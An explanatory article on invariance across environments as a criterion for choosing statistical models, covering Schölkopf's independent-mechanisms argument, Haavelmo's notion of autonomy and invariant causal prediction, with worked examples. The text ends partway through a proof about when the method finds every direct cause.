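# Invariance across environments as a criterion for fitting models: the argument and the debate

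## Fitting a model, and what invariance across environments means

A statistical model describes how one quantity, the target, depends on others, the predictors. For example, it might describe how a patient's recovery depends on age, dose and blood pressure. People usually choose among candidate models by comparing their accuracy on data like the data they already have. Several statisticians and computer scientists, among them Bernhard Schölkopf, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann, Nicolai Meinshausen and Elias Bareinboim, have argued in different ways that the relation a model describes should also stay the same when the setting changes, such as from one hospital to another or from one year to the next. They call this property invariance. They disagree about what it is useful for, and other researchers doubt that its benefits justify the loss of accuracy.

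### How modellers ordinarily choose

The usual recipe starts from a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction was. For a numerical target the common choice is the squared error, $(y - f(x))^2$. The risk of a model $f$ is its expected loss over the whole population. Nobody has the whole population, so the modeller takes the model with the lowest average loss on the $n$ cases in the sample:

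$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and least-squares regression is its most familiar case. If the data came from several hospitals, ERM pools them.

A flexible enough model can fit one sample perfectly and still predict the next one badly, so modellers use safeguards. In cross-validation, they split the data into, for example, ten parts, fit each model on nine, measure its error on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. They then choose the model with the lowest average held-out error. Another safeguard is to add a penalty for complexity to the average loss, such as a multiple of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, so that a predictor is included only if it reduces the loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

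Both safeguards deal with the accidents of a finite sample, but not with a change in the world, because they assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Even the held-out tenth is a random sample of the same data. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that researchers often create this similarity themselves. The original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of the popular MNIST version shuffled it so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers, which destroyed the record of what varied from writer to writer.

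A standard illustration is a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so a network can reach a low training error by sorting green pictures from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. If the photographs came in two batches, with 80% of cows on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass would be strong in both but differ in strength. That difference is a clue that the link depends on the environment, and pooling the batches discards it.

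### Environments and the equations behind them

An environment is a setting, such as a place, a period or an experimental condition, whose data follow one distribution. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the examples of ten countries, with the country known for every data point, and of economic data divided into blocks of consecutive dates. It distinguishes the environments in the data from the much larger collection in which someone may later want to predict, such as all the other countries or all future states of the economy. Invariance can be checked only across the environments in the data, but the hope is that it also holds across the larger collection.

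Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data used to fit a model and that of the data it is later used on. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, split it into two kinds. In covariate shift, the distribution of the predictors changes (a new hospital has older patients), but the distribution of the target given the predictors stays the same. In concept shift, the distribution of the target given the predictors also changes, so patients with the same readings have a different prognosis. Under covariate shift alone, the relation between the target and the full set of predictors is already invariant, so an invariance criterion has nothing to remove.

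Most of these authors reason about which relations will change by writing down a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. The target's direct causes, also called its parents, are the other variables in its equation. The equations run in one direction, like assignments in a computer program. "Y ← X₁ + noise" describes how Y comes about, but solving it for X₁ would not describe how X₁ comes about. An intervention is an outside change to one or more of the equations that leaves the others as they were. Knocking out a gene and replacing a hospital's scanner are both interventions. A new environment is the same system after some interventions.

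Suppose that no intervention touches the target's own equation, and that there is no hidden confounder, meaning an unmeasured variable that influences both a predictor and the target. Then the relation between the target and its direct causes is invariant, and Bühlmann rightly calls the proof trivial. The distribution of Y at given values of its causes depends only on the function in Y's equation and on the noise, and neither has changed. (Why real mechanisms should be so obliging is another question; Schölkopf's answer is that nature's mechanisms operate independently of one another.)

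The definition of invariance itself needs no causal vocabulary. Write $X_S$ for the predictors in a chosen set $S$. The set is invariant across a collection of environments if

$$P_e(Y \mid X_S) = P_{e'}(Y \mid X_S) \quad \text{for all environments } e, e'.$$

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen adopted this form in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015; journal version 2016), which started the present line of work. In the hospital example, once a doctor knows $X_S$, also knowing which hospital it is does not help predict Y.

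### Two predictors, two environments

A slight variant of a system in *Invariant Risk Minimization* is small enough to work through by hand:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{noise}, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + M.$$

In this example, $X_1$ is exposure to a toxin, $Y$ is the severity of the disease it causes, and $X_2$ is a laboratory reading of that severity. All the noise terms are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. $N$ always has variance 1, and $M$ has variance $v$. In environment 1, $X_1$ has variance 1 and $v = 1$. In environment 2, $X_1$ has variance 4 and $v = 4$, so exposure varies more and the laboratory reading is less precise. The equation for $Y$ is the same in both environments.

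We can try four sets of predictors. With $X_2$ alone, the least-squares coefficient is its covariance with $Y$ divided by its own variance. This coefficient is 2/3 in environment 1, with a residual variance of 2 − 4/3 = 0.67, and 5/9 in environment 2, with a residual variance of 5 − 25/9 = 2.22. With both predictors, the coefficients are $v/(v+1)$ on $X_1$ and $1/(v+1)$ on $X_2$, and the residual variance is $v/(v+1)$. The last column of the table gives the error of a single fit to equal amounts of data from the two environments.

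| Predictors | Coefficients, env. 1 | Coefficients, env. 2 | Residual variance, env. 1 | Residual variance, env. 2 | Error of pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 2.22 | 1.46 |
| X₁ and X₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.71 |

Ordinary selection takes both predictors. The pooled least-squares equations are $2.5b_1 + 2.5b_2 = 2.5$ and $2.5b_1 + 6b_2 = 3.5$, so the coefficients are 5/7 and 2/7 and the error is 5/7, about 0.71, against 1 for $X_1$ alone. With plenty of data, cross-validation also selects both, since every random held-out part is the same half-and-half mixture of the environments. Holding out whole environments still favors both predictors, but only narrowly. Coefficients from environment 1 give an error of 1.25 in environment 2, and coefficients from environment 2 give 0.68 in environment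 1, for an average of 0.965, slightly below the error of 1 for $X_1$ alone.

But only the row for $X_1$ is the same in both. The appropriate weight for $X_2$ depends on the laboratory's precision, which differs between the two environments.

The pooled fit predicts better than $X_1$ alone in both environments, with errors of 0.59 and 0.84 compared with 1. In a new environment its error is $(25 + 4v)/49$, which reaches 1 at $v = 6$ and grows without limit as $v$ increases, while the error of $X_1$ stays at 1 whatever happens in the laboratory. A modeller who is sure that $v$ will stay below 6 therefore loses accuracy by dropping $X_2$.

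### What "the same relation" can mean

Authors who all write "invariant" do not all mean the definition above. Four versions are in common use:

1. The same conditional distribution: $P_e(Y \mid X_S)$ does not depend on the environment $e$.
2. The same conditional mean: $\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid X_S = x]$ does not depend on $e$, though the scatter around it may.
3. The same best coefficients: least-squares regression of $Y$ on $X_S$ gives the same answer in every environment.
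4. The same error: one fixed predictor has the same risk in every environment.

The first version implies the second, but not the other way round. In the original system of Arjovsky and colleagues, the noise in $Y$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The mean of $Y$ given $X_1$ is still $X_1$ in both, so the second version holds and the first does not. They count this in favour of the weaker version, because noise levels vary in real problems and the best prediction does not depend on them. There are also intermediate versions. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, a 2020 comparison of the two objectives, requires the mean and the variance to be the same in every environment, and *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) requires this of a chosen quantile, such as the median.

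For squared error, the conditional mean is the best prediction. The second version therefore means that the same predictor built on $X_S$ is optimal in every environment, which is how Arjovsky and colleagues define invariance for neural networks. *A robust assessment for invariant representations* (2024) calls this the minimal requirement that all invariant-learning methods share. That claim is too broad, because it holds only when the modeller can choose among all functions of $X_S$. If only linear functions are allowed, the second and third versions are no longer equivalent.

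Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, give a counterexample. Let $Z$ take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, with each value as likely as its negative, and let $Y = Z^3$ in every environment, with no noise. The best-fitting straight line has slope $(1 + 15t)/(1 + 3t)$, where $t$ is the probability that $Z$ is 2 or −2. If $t$ is 0.1 in one environment and 0.9 in another, the slopes are 1.92 and 3.92. A modeller who compared regression coefficients would wrongly conclude that the relation was unstable, when only the distribution of $Z$ had changed. If the conditional mean is linear in $X_S$, the slopes can't differ in this way, and the second version does imply the third.

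Conversely, the least-squares line can be the same across environments when the conditional mean is not. Let $X$ be standard normal in two environments, and let the mean of $Y$ given $X = x$ be $x$ in one and $x + x^2 - 1$ in the other. The least-squares line has slope 1 and intercept 0 in both. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) gives separate names to sets of variables that are invariant in the conditional mean and sets that are invariant only in the least-squares sense, and acknowledges that its procedure establishes only the second property.

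Equal error follows from the first version if $Y$ is equally noisy at every value of $X_S$. Otherwise, an environment with more of the noisier cases will have a larger error even if the relation is unchanged. Equal error alone also proves little. For example, if $Y = X + \text{noise}$ in one environment and $Y = -X + \text{noise}$ in the other, always predicting 0 gives the same error in both. Krueger and colleagues prove that with enough different interventions on the predictors, equal error singles out the target's true equation. In the two-predictor example, two environments are enough, because the errors of the rule $b_1X_1 + b_2X_2$ differ by $3(1 - b_1 - b_2)^2 + 3b_2^2$, which is zero only when $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$.

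The choice of version changes the result for the row of the table with no predictors. The best prediction is then the mean of $Y$, which is 0 in both environments, so the empty set passes the second and third versions. It fails the first and fourth because the variance of $Y$ rises from 2 to 5. Only $X_1$ passes all four. One reason nobody proposes to choose models by the weaker versions without also considering how well the models predict is that the empty set can pass them.

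The conditional distributions or means of two environments can be compared only at predictor values that occur in both. If one hospital treats only patients under 40 and another only patients over 60, there is no age at which to compare them, so the definition of invariance is satisfied without any evidence. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, therefore restricts invariance to predictor values that occur in all the environments.

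### Indifference to rotation is a different property

In machine learning, "invariance" often refers to symmetry. *Symmetry and Complexity in Object-Centric Deep Active Inference Models* (2023) defines a function $F$ as invariant under a group of transformations if $F(g \cdot x) = F(x)$ for every transformation $g$ and every input $x$. A classifier that gives a picture the same label when the picture is turned on its side is invariant to that rotation. One can check this on a single image, without a second environment or the correct label. Invariance across environments is instead about how the target relates to the predictors, and checking it takes labelled data from at least two environments.

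Either property can hold without the other. A classifier that uses only the average colour of a photograph gives the same output when the photograph is rotated, but it will still mistake the cow on the beach for a camel. A model that predicts disease severity from exposure rightly gives a different answer for every exposure, while the relation between exposure and severity is the same in both environments. Some researchers have tried to combine the two ideas. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) treats stable mechanisms as a symmetry of the causal model, in which the transformation exchanges the mechanisms of the observed system for those of the system after an intervention. More practically, Bai and colleagues collect pairs of inputs, such as the same bird against two backgrounds, and make the predictor's output insensitive to whatever differs within each pair, hoping that it will then work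 in new environments.

The similar term "invariant representation" also causes confusion. In some methods, it means features whose own distribution is the same in every environment. Such a method would discard $X_1$ in the worked example, because its variance is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, and so would lose the only stable predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same objection using their version of the system.

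### Rejecting, penalising, constraining

After choosing one of the versions, modellers use it in one of three ways.

Peters and colleagues test each candidate set of predictors and discard those for which the data contradict invariance. In practice they compare only the coefficients and the residual variance, which fully determine the conditional distribution when the data are Gaussian, as in the table. With enough data, the test would discard every row there except $X_1$. Predictive accuracy doesn't affect the decision. A set can survive without being invariant if there are too few data to detect the violation, and with twenty patients per hospital nearly every set survives. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, assign each candidate set a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it.

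Invariance can also enter as a penalty. The modeller minimises

$$\text{average error} + \lambda \times \text{departure from invariance},$$

and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate. Peters (2019), in *A stability upgrade for data-driven models*, presents the matter to a seminar audience in just these terms, as a trade-off between invariance and predictive power. Take the difference between the two environments' errors as the departure, and the example shows what the dial does. At $\lambda = 0$ the coefficients are the pooled ones, 0.71 and 0.29. At $\lambda = 1$ they are 0.85 and 0.15, and the pooled error has risen from 0.71 to 0.78. At $\lambda = 10$ they are 0.97 and 0.03, with an error of 0.94. The awkward part is choosing $\lambda$. Cross-validation on the pooled data is no help, because the penalty only ever raises the pooled error, and with enough data the procedure would set $\lambda$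 to zero.

The strictest approach treats invariance as a hard constraint and chooses the most accurate of the exactly invariant models. In the example this gives $X_1$ with coefficient 1, which the penalised solutions approach as $\lambda$ grows. Arjovsky and colleagues first state their objective in this form, then replace the constraint with a penalty because the constrained problem contains a separate optimisation for every environment. A constraint on estimated coefficients also has to allow some tolerance, because estimates from finite samples in two hospitals never match exactly.

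A constraint also doesn't account for how much a discarded predictor improves predictions. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the cows and camels in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. In their example, the background matches the animal in 95% of the pictures in one environment and 70% in the other. A strictly invariant model drops the background because its usefulness varies, although it would help in any new environment where more than half of the pictures match. They therefore prefer a penalty that can be adjusted to give the most predictive model, the invariant one, or something in between.

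## Schölkopf's argument from stable mechanisms

The relation between a target and its direct causes is invariant if a change of environment does not alter the target's own equation. This is a strong assumption, since it is not obvious why a move to another hospital or another decade would alter the other equations but not that one. Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine-learning researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, has developed a general explanation since about 2010. Economists had worked out a good part of it by the 1940s.

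### Autonomy in econometrics

In *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, Trygve Haavelmo (1944) describes how economists who fitted theoretical relations to past data repeatedly found that a simpler relation, with fewer variables than the theory required, fitted just as well. The simpler relation then broke down when new data arrived. In Haavelmo's view, the variables had moved together in the past because several relations held at once. This tempted economists to drop the parts of the theory that would have explained the later break.

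Haavelmo gives the example of someone who drives a car on a flat, dry road. The driver can measure a very accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the top speed, and can use it to drive at any chosen speed. But that relation depends on every working part of the car, and a change in any of them can ruin it. Haavelmo says that it has little autonomy, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction have much more autonomy, because they describe how some parts work whatever happens in the others.

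In mathematical form, suppose that $m$ equations $f_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 0$ describe an economy, and that the last $n - m$ variables come from outside it. One can solve the system and write each of the first $m$ variables as a function of the outside ones:

$$x_j = u_j(x_{m+1}, \dots, x_n), \quad j = 1, \dots, m.$$

The original and solved systems describe the past equally well. If only $f_1$ is replaced, the other $m - 1$ original equations still hold, but in general the whole solved system changes. Haavelmo therefore defines a relation's autonomy by the share of the economy's plausible structures in which that relation holds.

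He doubted that calculation could find autonomous relations. The algebra does not distinguish the original equations from the solved ones, so choosing the original ones takes "intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art". He also distinguished a relation's autonomy, which concerns the changes that could happen, from its persistence in the data, which depends on the changes that did happen.

*Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) cites John Aldrich's 1989 history of autonomy in economics for Frisch's view that the most basic question about any relation is how autonomous it is. According to the proceedings *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans used the word in a slightly different sense, calling a relation autonomous if one could take it out of one model and insert it into another.

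The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1989), in *A Case Study in Realism*, points out that Frisch and Haavelmo took an autonomous relation both to describe the inner workings of the system and to survive change. A relation can do one without the other. Pressing the accelerator causes a car to speed up, but it stops doing so if someone rearranges the engine. Conversely, the econometricians Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard looked for relations that would survive a change of policy without claiming to have found the underlying structure. Schölkopf, like Haavelmo, expects stability because of the mechanism.

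### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Schölkopf restates autonomy for probability distributions. If there are no hidden confounders and no causal loops, the joint distribution of all the variables splits into one factor per variable:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid \text{PA}_i),$$

where $\text{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$. Probability theory allows many other factorisations of the same distribution, but only in this one does each factor correspond to one equation of the structural causal model. Schölkopf calls these factors mechanisms. His principle of independent causal mechanisms is that they neither influence nor inform one another. Changing one leaves the others as they were, and knowing some of them does not help anyone to guess another. (The variables themselves can be as strongly correlated as they like.)

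Schölkopf's favourite example uses the altitudes and average temperatures of weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but the temperature at a given altitude should be similar in both, because the same physics produces it. The reverse relation, the altitude of a station at a given temperature, depends on how many high stations each country has, so it doesn't carry over from one country to the other. In *Causality*, a set of lecture slides, Schölkopf expects even the first relation to hold only across countries "in a similar climate zone".

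The 2019 paper adds the hypothesis that small shifts in a distribution usually affect only a few of the mechanisms. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), which Schölkopf wrote with six colleagues, calls this the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis and presents it as a consequence of independent mechanisms.

The toxin example shows why the choice of factorisation matters. Exposure causes severity, and severity causes the laboratory reading, so the causal factors are P(exposure), P(severity | exposure) and P(reading | severity). If a second town differs from the first only in the variance of exposure, which is 4 instead of 1, then only P(exposure) changes among these factors. The backward factors of the same distribution are P(reading), P(severity | reading) and P(exposure | severity), and all three change. The variance of the reading rises from 3 to 6, the coefficient of severity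 on the reading from 2/3 to 5/6, and the coefficient of exposure on severity from 1/2 to 4/5.

But it is too strong to call the hypothesis a "consequence" of independence. If mechanisms are independent, changing one does not change the others. Several could still change at the same time for separate reasons, or because one outside event affects them all. Sparsity therefore needs the further assumption that such changes are rare. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) are more careful in *From statistical to causal learning*, a paper for the International Congress of Mathematicians. They list sparse mechanism shift among their principles, but they introduce it with "we hypothesize" and describe it as consistent with independence.

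### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Schölkopf recalls that his interest began with an urban legend about a neural network that learned to recognise types of tank. It turned out to rely on the weather or the time of day, which happened to differ between the photographs of each type. He hoped that a classifier built on causal mechanisms would not rely on such coincidences. But he and his colleagues noticed that classifiers more often predict causes from effects, which he calls anticausal prediction, than effects from causes.

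In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues worked out what the causal direction implies in the simplest case, with one cause, one effect and no hidden confounder. Most of the paper lists situations and the assumptions each would need, and they prove no theorems.

When the input causes the label, as in predicting a protein from its mRNA sequence, a change in the distribution of inputs gives no reason to expect P(label | input) to change. The fitted model may still need adjusting, because a simple curve chosen to fit well where most of the old inputs were can fit badly where most of the new ones are.

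When the label causes the input, the stable part is P(input | label). A handwritten 7 comes from someone's intention to write a 7, and symptoms come from a disease. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. Where 10% of patients have the disease, half of those with the symptom are ill. Where only 1% have it, the figure is about 8%. The disease produces the symptom in the same way in both places, but the relation a classifier learns, P(disease | symptom), has changed a great deal. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend modelling P(input | label) and then using Bayes' rule with the new frequency of the label:

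$$P'(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P'(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(x \mid y')\,P'(y')}.$$

A clinic can sometimes estimate the new frequency of a disease without any new diagnoses. If a fraction $\pi$ of patients are ill, the symptom appears in $0.1 + 0.8\pi$ of them, so a clinic that sees it in 10.8% of patients can infer that 1% are ill. That inference fails if the disease has started to produce the symptom less often, and the clinic can't tell from unlabelled patients alone whether this has happened or the disease has become rarer. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer only what they call rough ideas for solving it, under extra assumptions about the noise.

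Schölkopf and his colleagues make a surprising prediction about semi-supervised learning, in which a modeller adds many unlabelled inputs to a small labelled sample. The unlabelled inputs give information only about P(input). If the input is the cause of the label, P(input) carries no information about P(label | input), so the extra data don't help. They can help if the input is the effect, because P(input) may then carry such information.

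A deterministic example shows how values of the effect can help predict the cause. Let the cause $C$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the effect be $E = C^2$. The distribution of $C$ contains no information about the squaring mechanism. The density of $E$ at $e$, however, is $1/(2\sqrt{e})$, which is also the slope of the inverse function $\sqrt{e}$. Someone who knew that $C$ was uniform and that $E$ increased with $C$ could therefore work out the inverse function from values of $E$ alone. Real causes are seldom uniform, but Schölkopf cites a more general result for deterministic relations. It states that, under one measure of dependence, zero dependence between the distribution of the cause and the mechanism implies positive dependence between the distribution of the effect and the inverse mechanism.

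### The benchmark results

To check the prediction, Schölkopf and colleagues took the results of three earlier studies of semi-supervised methods and sorted the data sets by causal direction. They counted a data set as anticausal or confounded if at least one input was an effect of the label or shared an unmeasured cause with it.

The first study they looked at covered eight data sets and eleven semi-supervised methods, with 100 labelled cases. Unlabelled data helped on most of the anticausal or confounded data sets but did not help significantly on the single causal one. However, many of these methods had access to the test inputs during fitting, which could improve accuracy whatever the causal direction. A cleaner comparison came from 26 data sets on which other researchers had run six classifiers with and without self-training, in which a classifier adds its own predicted labels to the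 training data. Self-training reduced the error on several of the anticausal or confounded data sets but brought no significant gain on the three causal ones.

The remaining study used 31 distinct regression data sets. Here the authors assigned the causal directions before analysing the results. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal data sets (p = 0.0156) and usually made little difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.65).

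The results are all in the predicted direction, but they come from few data sets. With seven data sets, 0.0156 is the lowest p-value that a two-sided test of this kind can give, so the anticausal result could not have been stronger. The causal result is weaker, since failing to find an effect in nine data sets is not good evidence that there is none. The authors also call their sorting of the classification data sets subjective. They counted a data set as causal if they believed that the inputs and the label were dependent mainly because the inputs caused the label.

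More importantly, this is evidence for only half of the principle. Semi-supervised learning tests whether mechanisms *inform* one another within a single distribution, but the case for invariance depends on whether they *influence* one another when the environment changes, which the survey didn't examine. Schölkopf's slides report a later survey of language-processing studies, made with Zhijing Jin and Julius von Kügelgen, that covered both questions. Semi-supervised learning again worked better on anticausal tasks, while adapting a model to a new domain worked better on causal ones, as the principle predicts.

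### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the argument that runs through these papers is this:

1. People often use a model on data whose distribution differs from that of the data they fitted it on.
2. Such a shift alters some mechanisms and spares others.
3. It often spares the mechanism that produces the target.
4. A good fit to the pooled data does not separate stable relations from unstable ones.
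5. Differences between environments can separate them.

Therefore, among models that fit well, a modeller should prefer those whose relation is the same in every environment.

Premise 1 is an observation, and hardly anyone disputes it. The open question is how large the shifts are in a given application.

Premise 2 is the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, a conjecture about how the world changes. It is plausible for altitude and temperature, where the physics stays the same and only the geography differs. It is less plausible for an economy in a recession, when incomes, prices and lending rules may all change within months.

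Premise 2 doesn't give premise 3 enough support. Suppose a system has ten mechanisms, and each has an even chance of changing in any shift, independently of the rest. All ten change in only one shift out of 1,024, so nearly every shift leaves at least one mechanism unchanged. But the target's mechanism changes half the time. A modeller has to know something about that particular mechanism to believe that it will stay the same. Schölkopf and colleagues have such a reason for gene splicing, because the basic machinery may have stayed the same across species whose genomes differ. Schölkopf also considers a lender that predicts repayment from an applicant's debts and address. Applicants who learn how the score works may move to a richer neighbourhood, which probably won't make them more likely to repay, whereas paying off a debt probably will.

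A disease whose definition changes is a much harder case. In 1997 the American Diabetes Association lowered the fasting glucose level for a diagnosis of diabetes from 140 to 126 milligrams per decilitre. Suppose a model predicts the diagnosis from age and weight, and that for some combination of the two, glucose is normally distributed with mean 120 and standard deviation 15. The new threshold raises the probability of a diagnosis from 9% to 34%. Predicting from glucose, the direct cause of the diagnosis, doesn't help, because a patient at 130 used to be classed as healthy and is now classed as diabetic. Modelling symptoms given the diagnosis doesn't help either, because the diagnosed group now includes milder cases.

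The shift here is as sparse as possible, since only one mechanism has changed, but that mechanism is the target's. The closest case in the 2012 paper is "concept drift", where the function linking cause and effect changes and the noise does not. The paper's remedy is to learn the new function from labelled cases in the new environment, which does not help someone who has to predict before those cases exist. A better solution is to predict glucose, whose relation to age and weight the committee did not change, and then apply the current threshold. This fits Haavelmo's remark that autonomy is relative and that a more basic system may lie beneath any given one. But it works only because doctors know the rule and measure the quantity it applies to. A psychiatric diagnosis that depends on a clinician's judgement may have no equivalent to glucose.

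Premise 4 is a matter of mathematics. Haavelmo's original and solved equations fit the past equally well, and the pooled regression in the toxin example keeps the unstable laboratory reading no matter how much data there is.

Premise 5 combines a deduction with an induction. The deduction is that a relation that differs between two environments is not stable across them. The induction is from agreement to stability, and Haavelmo's distinction applies to it because a relation that has persisted through the changes in the data may still fail under a change that has not yet occurred. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen also argue that the correct causal factorisation should explain the differences between data sets by changes in one or a few factors, while a wrong one needs changes in many. In the 2019 paper Schölkopf suggests thinking of this as compression, where the right structure should give the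 shortest description of several data sets together because the mechanisms they share need describing only once. Even Judea Pearl, who holds that a causal model must come before the data, has written that causal discovery may work best under slightly varying conditions, because these destroy accidental independencies. Invariant causal prediction later turned the premise into a statistical test.

The conclusion also depends on the direction of prediction. When every available predictor is an effect of the target, as when a disease is predicted from symptoms or scans, P(target | predictors) stays the same only if both the frequency of the disease and the way it produces its symptoms stay the same. By Schölkopf's own account, we should expect P(predictors | target) to be the stable distribution. For such problems, his argument is a better reason to model the symptoms given the disease, and update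 the disease's frequency in each new place, than to look for an invariant regression of disease on symptoms.

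## Invariance as a test for direct causes

Schölkopf argues from causes to stability. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, reverse the argument. If the model with all the direct causes is invariant, then someone who does not know the causes can look for them among the invariant models. The aim is to identify causes and state how likely the list is to be wrong, not to predict accurately. In his lecture slides *Inhomogenous large-scale data*, Bühlmann presents this reversal as the surprising part.

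The method, now called invariant causal prediction (ICP), was presented to the Royal Statistical Society in May 2016. The society's journal printed the paper with some two dozen comments and a reply, which contain much of the best criticism.

### The assumption and the algorithm

In the linear case, the authors assume that there is a vector of coefficients $\gamma^*$, with nonzero entries for a set $S^*$ of predictors, such that in every environment $e$

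$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e.$$

The noise $\varepsilon^e$ must have the same distribution in every environment and be independent of the predictors in $S^*$. The predictors themselves may change in any way. The assumption is deliberately stated without the word "cause". If there is no hidden confounder and no intervention on $Y$'s own equation, the direct causes form a set that satisfies it. Other sets may satisfy it too, as Philip Dawid and Vanessa Didelez objected, and the guarantee below holds for every set that does.

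The environments can be designed experiments or subsets of a single observational dataset. A researcher may split the dataset by any variable that $Y$ does not influence, such as one whose value was fixed before that of $Y$. Splitting by $Y$ itself, or by one of its effects, would break the invariance assumption.

ICP then has three steps.

1. For every subset $S$ of the predictors, including the empty one, test at level $\alpha$ whether $S$ satisfies the assumption.
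2. Output the intersection of all the accepted sets, written $\hat S$.
3. For each accepted set, regress $Y$ on it using the pooled data and compute a $1-\alpha$ confidence region for the coefficients, with zero for every variable outside the set. The final region is the union of these.

The method takes the intersection of the accepted sets because any of them might be the true one, and a variable that belongs to all of them is a direct cause whichever set is right. For the same reason, it takes the union of a variable's confidence intervals across the accepted sets, which must include zero if any of those sets omits the variable. The resulting intervals can therefore be very wide, as in the paper's study of American pupils, where 1,565 of 8,192 sets were accepted.

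### Two ways to test a set

The first test, which goes back to the economist Gregory Chow (1960), checks whether a regression fitted elsewhere predicts an environment as well as it should. For each environment $e$, the researcher fits least squares to the data from all the other environments and collects the $n_e$ prediction errors in $e$ in a vector $D$. The test statistic is

$$\frac{D^\top \Sigma_D^{-1} D}{\hat\sigma^2\, n_e},$$

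where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the residual variance in the other environments and $\Sigma_D$ allows for the uncertainty of the fitted coefficients. If the set is invariant and the noise is Gaussian, this follows an F distribution and should be close to 1. The researcher rejects the set if the p-value is below $\alpha$ divided by the number of environments in any environment.

In the toxin example, a regression fitted to plenty of data from environment 1 and used in environment 2 gives a ratio of 1 with exposure alone, 3.5 with the laboratory reading alone, and 2.5 with either both predictors or none.

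The second test is faster but only approximate. The researcher fits one regression to the pooled data and then compares the residuals of each environment with those of the rest, using a t-test for their means and an F-test for their variances. The test ignores uncertainty in the estimated coefficients, but it extends easily to logistic and nonlinear regression.

It can also be less sensitive, because the pooled model is fitted to data from every environment. With both predictors in the toxin example, the residual variances are 0.59 and 0.84, a ratio of only 1.4. In a typical sample of 50 patients per environment, that difference is not significant, so the set with both predictors passes along with exposure alone. The empty set and the laboratory reading alone fail, with ratios of 2.5 and 3.2. The intersection of the accepted sets is exposure, which is correct even though one of those sets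 is not invariant. With 20 patients per environment, a ratio of 2.5 is no longer significant after the corrections for multiple comparisons, so the empty set passes and the output is empty.

### Why the output is safe

The proof of the guarantee takes two lines. If the test accepts $S^*$, then $S^*$ is one of the sets in the intersection, so $\hat S$ cannot contain anything outside it. A valid test rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Hence

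$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \;\ge\; P(\text{the test accepts } S^*) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha.$$

The confidence region covers the true coefficients with probability at least $1-2\alpha$, because it misses them only if the test rejects $S^*$ or the region computed for $S^*$ misses them.

Ten predictors require 1,024 tests, but no correction for multiple testing is needed, because the output can include a variable that is not a direct cause only if $S^*$ is rejected. Accepting a wrong set can remove variables from the output but never add any.

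The output can be empty for several reasons. The empty set may pass the test, which happens whenever the target's distribution shows no detectable change across environments, and always happens with a single environment. The accepted sets may also have no member in common, for instance if two instruments measure the same cause almost equally well and each passes without the other. Or every set may fail, which suggests that the model is wrong. Niels Richard Hansen pointed out that, by mathematical convention, the intersection of no sets is the set of all predictors, but the method's definition makes it empty. In each case the researcher learns little but does not identify a false cause.

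That is a virtue, but not enough on its own, since a procedure that always returned the empty set would also satisfy the theorem. Kuang-Yao Lee, Tianqi Liu and Hongyu Zhao asked for a lower bound on the probability that the answer is both correct and non-empty, which the theorem does not give. How much ICP finds depends on what happens to vary across the environments.

### When it finds every direct cause

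For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the output is exactly the set of direct causes under any one of these conditions:

- For each predictor there is an experiment that fixes that predictor alone at a value different from its usual mean.
- For each predictor there is an experiment that changes the mean or the variance of that predictor's noise alone.
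- There is one additional environment in which the noise of all the predictors changes at once, by random factors with a continuous distribution.

The proof for the first condition shows how the experiments rule out sets that omit a direct cause. Suppose such a set were invariant. Its residual would equal the noise plus a weighted sum $\sum_k \alpha_k X_k$ with at least one nonzero weight. Among the variables with nonzero weights, take one, $X_j$, that influences none of the others. In the experiment that fixes $X_j$ at the value $a$, the mean of the residual shifts by the nonzero amount $\alpha_j(a - \mathbb{E}X_j)$. So the residual's distribution changes, which contradicts invariance.

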